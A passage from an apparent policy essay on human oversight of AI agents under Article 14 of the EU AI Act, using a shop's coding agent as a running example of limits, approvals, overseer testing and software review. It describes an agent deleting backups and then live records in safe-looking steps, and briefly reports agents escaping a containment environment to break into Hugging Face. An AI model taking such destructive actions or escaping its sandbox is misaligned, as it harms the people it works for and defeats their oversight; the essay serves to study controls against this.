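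Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may struggle to tell reliably which actions are consequential. Some harm also comes from a series of steps that each seem safe. For example, an agent could delete a shop's old backups to free space, which looks harmless because the live records still exist, and later clear the live records, on the assumption that the shop has backups. Checking each command separately might let both through.

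The shop can make this rule much easier to apply by keeping a daily copy of its records where the agent can't reach it. If the agent then deleted the live records, the shop would lose at most a day's orders. A legal duty to keep such a copy would cost the shop little, and an inspector could check compliance by asking the shop to restore its data from the copy.

### Limits set beforehand

Baum and Laux describe anticipatory control, in which people set an automated system's limits before it acts and revise them after seeing how it behaves. The possibility of revision distinguishes this from ordinary design. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can still adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a range fixed by law.

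The shop could bar its agent from the backups and let it delete no more than 100 records an hour. If the deletions began at two and the owner arrived at eight, the agent would have removed at most 600 records, rather than the whole database in under a minute. The owner could then tighten the limit or find out why the agent kept reaching it. German and British driving law works partly this way, since officials decide in advance where a vehicle may drive itself.

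Limits have the great advantage of not depending on anyone's constant attention. But they stop only the kinds of damage that somebody has anticipated, and the agent can still do harm within them, for example by changing 100 prices an hour. People may also relax a limit when it gets in the way and never restore it. Limits also depend on the software that enforces them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an environment meant to contain them.

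Setting limits in advance would not satisfy Article 14 on its own, because it does not let a person correct a particular decision. For a high-risk system, such limits could reduce the number of emergencies, but someone would still need to be able to stop the system.

### Testing the overseer

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the most direct way to check whether they can is to test them. An inspector could plant dangerous commands among an agent's requests and count how many dangerous and how many safe commands the overseer refuses. For a coding agent, this test can be fairly realistic because the company can run it on a copy of its servers without risking the real ones.

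A short test gives only a rough answer. If the overseer refuses 12 of 20 planted commands, the result is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. With 60 refusals out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Few shops could realistically plant 100 commands for each employee. The agent's vendor could run the test with a large group of users, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and publish the results.

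The law would also need a pass mark. Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and that how well oversight works depends on the combination of technology, person and setting. Someone who passes a test in quiet conditions may fail on a busy afternoon. A regulator could begin without a pass mark and require companies only to publish their test results, which would at least let customers compare products.

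Records from real work can also help. In November 2024, the Government of Canada proposed in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) that departments document every human override and use the findings to correct faults. This would help departments improve the system, but they would learn little about the errors that people missed. The whole approach has a more basic problem for the shop, because there is no overseer to test at two in the morning.

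### Can software be the overseer?

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so the shop would probably be safer with the software than with a tired employee. Article 14 would not prevent the shop from using the software, because the agent isn't high-risk. For a high-risk system, the question is whether oversight "by natural persons" allows software to do some of the reviewing.

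The wording allows software to help with oversight. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, providers should include suitable "human-machine interface tools", and overseers should use whatever "interpretation tools and methods" are available. An assistant that flags doubtful credit scores for a bank employee to examine fits that description well. The provider may also build in an automatic block as an oversight measure.

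A system in which software did all the reviewing and no person could intervene would not comply with Article 14, because a program is not a natural person. Suppose instead that software reviews 10,000 decisions and sends 200 to a person, who can also open any of the others and stop the system. This probably complies, except where Article 14's two-person rule for biometric matches applies, though the GDPR's limits on automated decisions would still apply. No court has yet ruled on how much of the work a human overseer may leave to software.

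Baum and Laux distinguish between judging independently of a machine and judging through it, which helps with these cases. A bank employee who sees a warning, opens the file and checks the payslips judges independently. One who sees only the assistant's summary is in effect passing on the assistant's assessment. Baum and Laux add that this dependence can build up slowly, and give the example of an intensive care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that it shapes what they see as dangerous, even when they overrule it.

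A standard could protect the overseer's independence by requiring that they have access to the original documents and regularly review some cases the software did not flag. It could also require the assistant to run on a different model from the system it checks.

### What each option would do for the shop

| Option | Effect on the coding agent | Who would measure | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
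| Stricter reading of "level of autonomy" | None, because the agent is not high-risk | Standards bodies, then the provider | No agreed scale |
| New entry in Annex III | Might cover a water company's agent, but not the shop's | The Commission | Harm outside the eight areas |
| Autonomy certificate | Agent may run only up to its certified level | An independent certifier | Software may give the approvals |
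| Approval of irreversible acts | Deletion waits until morning | Software supplied by the vendor | Safe-looking steps that add up to a disaster |
| Limits set beforehand | At most 600 records lost by eight o'clock | The shop, or an auditor who reads the settings | Damage that nobody foresaw |
| Planted errors | None at night; shows whether a daytime overseer is any use | The vendor or an inspector | Tests only errors that somebody has imagined |
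| AI-assisted review | Probably blocks the deletion at once | The vendor | Checker and agent share a blind spot |

The shop would benefit most from limits, required approval for irreversible acts and an automated check, all of which work while the owner is asleep. A vendor could supply all three today, but requiring a shop to use them would take new legislation. The Commission and the standards bodies can act on the first two policy options without new legislation, but neither option would help the shop.

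### When better systems earn less supervision

All of these proposals are based on the assumption that more autonomy calls for more control. Greater capability can instead call for less, because below a certain error rate a reviewer adds more mistakes than they remove. Feng and colleagues accept that involving a user may make the result worse, for instance when the information is too complex for the user to understand. A duty that became stricter with every new model could therefore make some systems less accurate, and would penalize developers for improving them.

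Driving law offers the best answer so far, because it relaxes the human's duty only after the developer has produced evidence. The British government has proposed that vehicles should drive as safely as "careful and competent" humans, a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving while tired or drunk. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on the safety principles, lists specific behaviour the government would look for, such as anticipating hazards, dealing well with other road users and staying within the limits of the authorisation. Officials must review the whole fleet's performance each year, and they can suspend an authorisation while they investigate a suspected problem.

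The consultation cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles driven in the United States without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence, but it compares the cars with ordinary drivers rather than careful ones. The UK government also warns that it may not apply to other companies or to British roads.

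A similar standard for coding agents would require a long track record. If an agent has carried out n irreversible actions without a failure, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at 3/n. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 actions goes wrong would therefore take about 30,000 in a row without a failure. At 16 a night, the shop would need more than five years to reach that number, while a vendor with 10,000 similar customers would see 160,000 actions in one night. So only the vendor can realistically gather the evidence, and a regulator would have to make sure that the vendor hears about failures, since a customer may not notice a missing record for months.

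The evidence also becomes outdated when the vendor replaces the model, because the old record shows little about how the new one will behave, even if it scores better on every test. Canada's rule that an upgrade calls for a fresh assessment and Feng's rule on renewing certificates both reflect this. A regulator could let a new model start with tighter limits and relax them over some weeks as its record grows. The record should come from the kind of work the agent will do and include deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave, because a long period without incidents shows little about how it would respond to an attack.

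Evidence that an AI system is reliable justifies less supervision only where supervision exists to prevent errors. If a platform wants to close a driver's account, the driver has a claim to a human decision even if the software has never been wrong. Nobody has such a claim when an AI agent tidies a shop's order records, so a good enough track record could justify letting the agent work alone.
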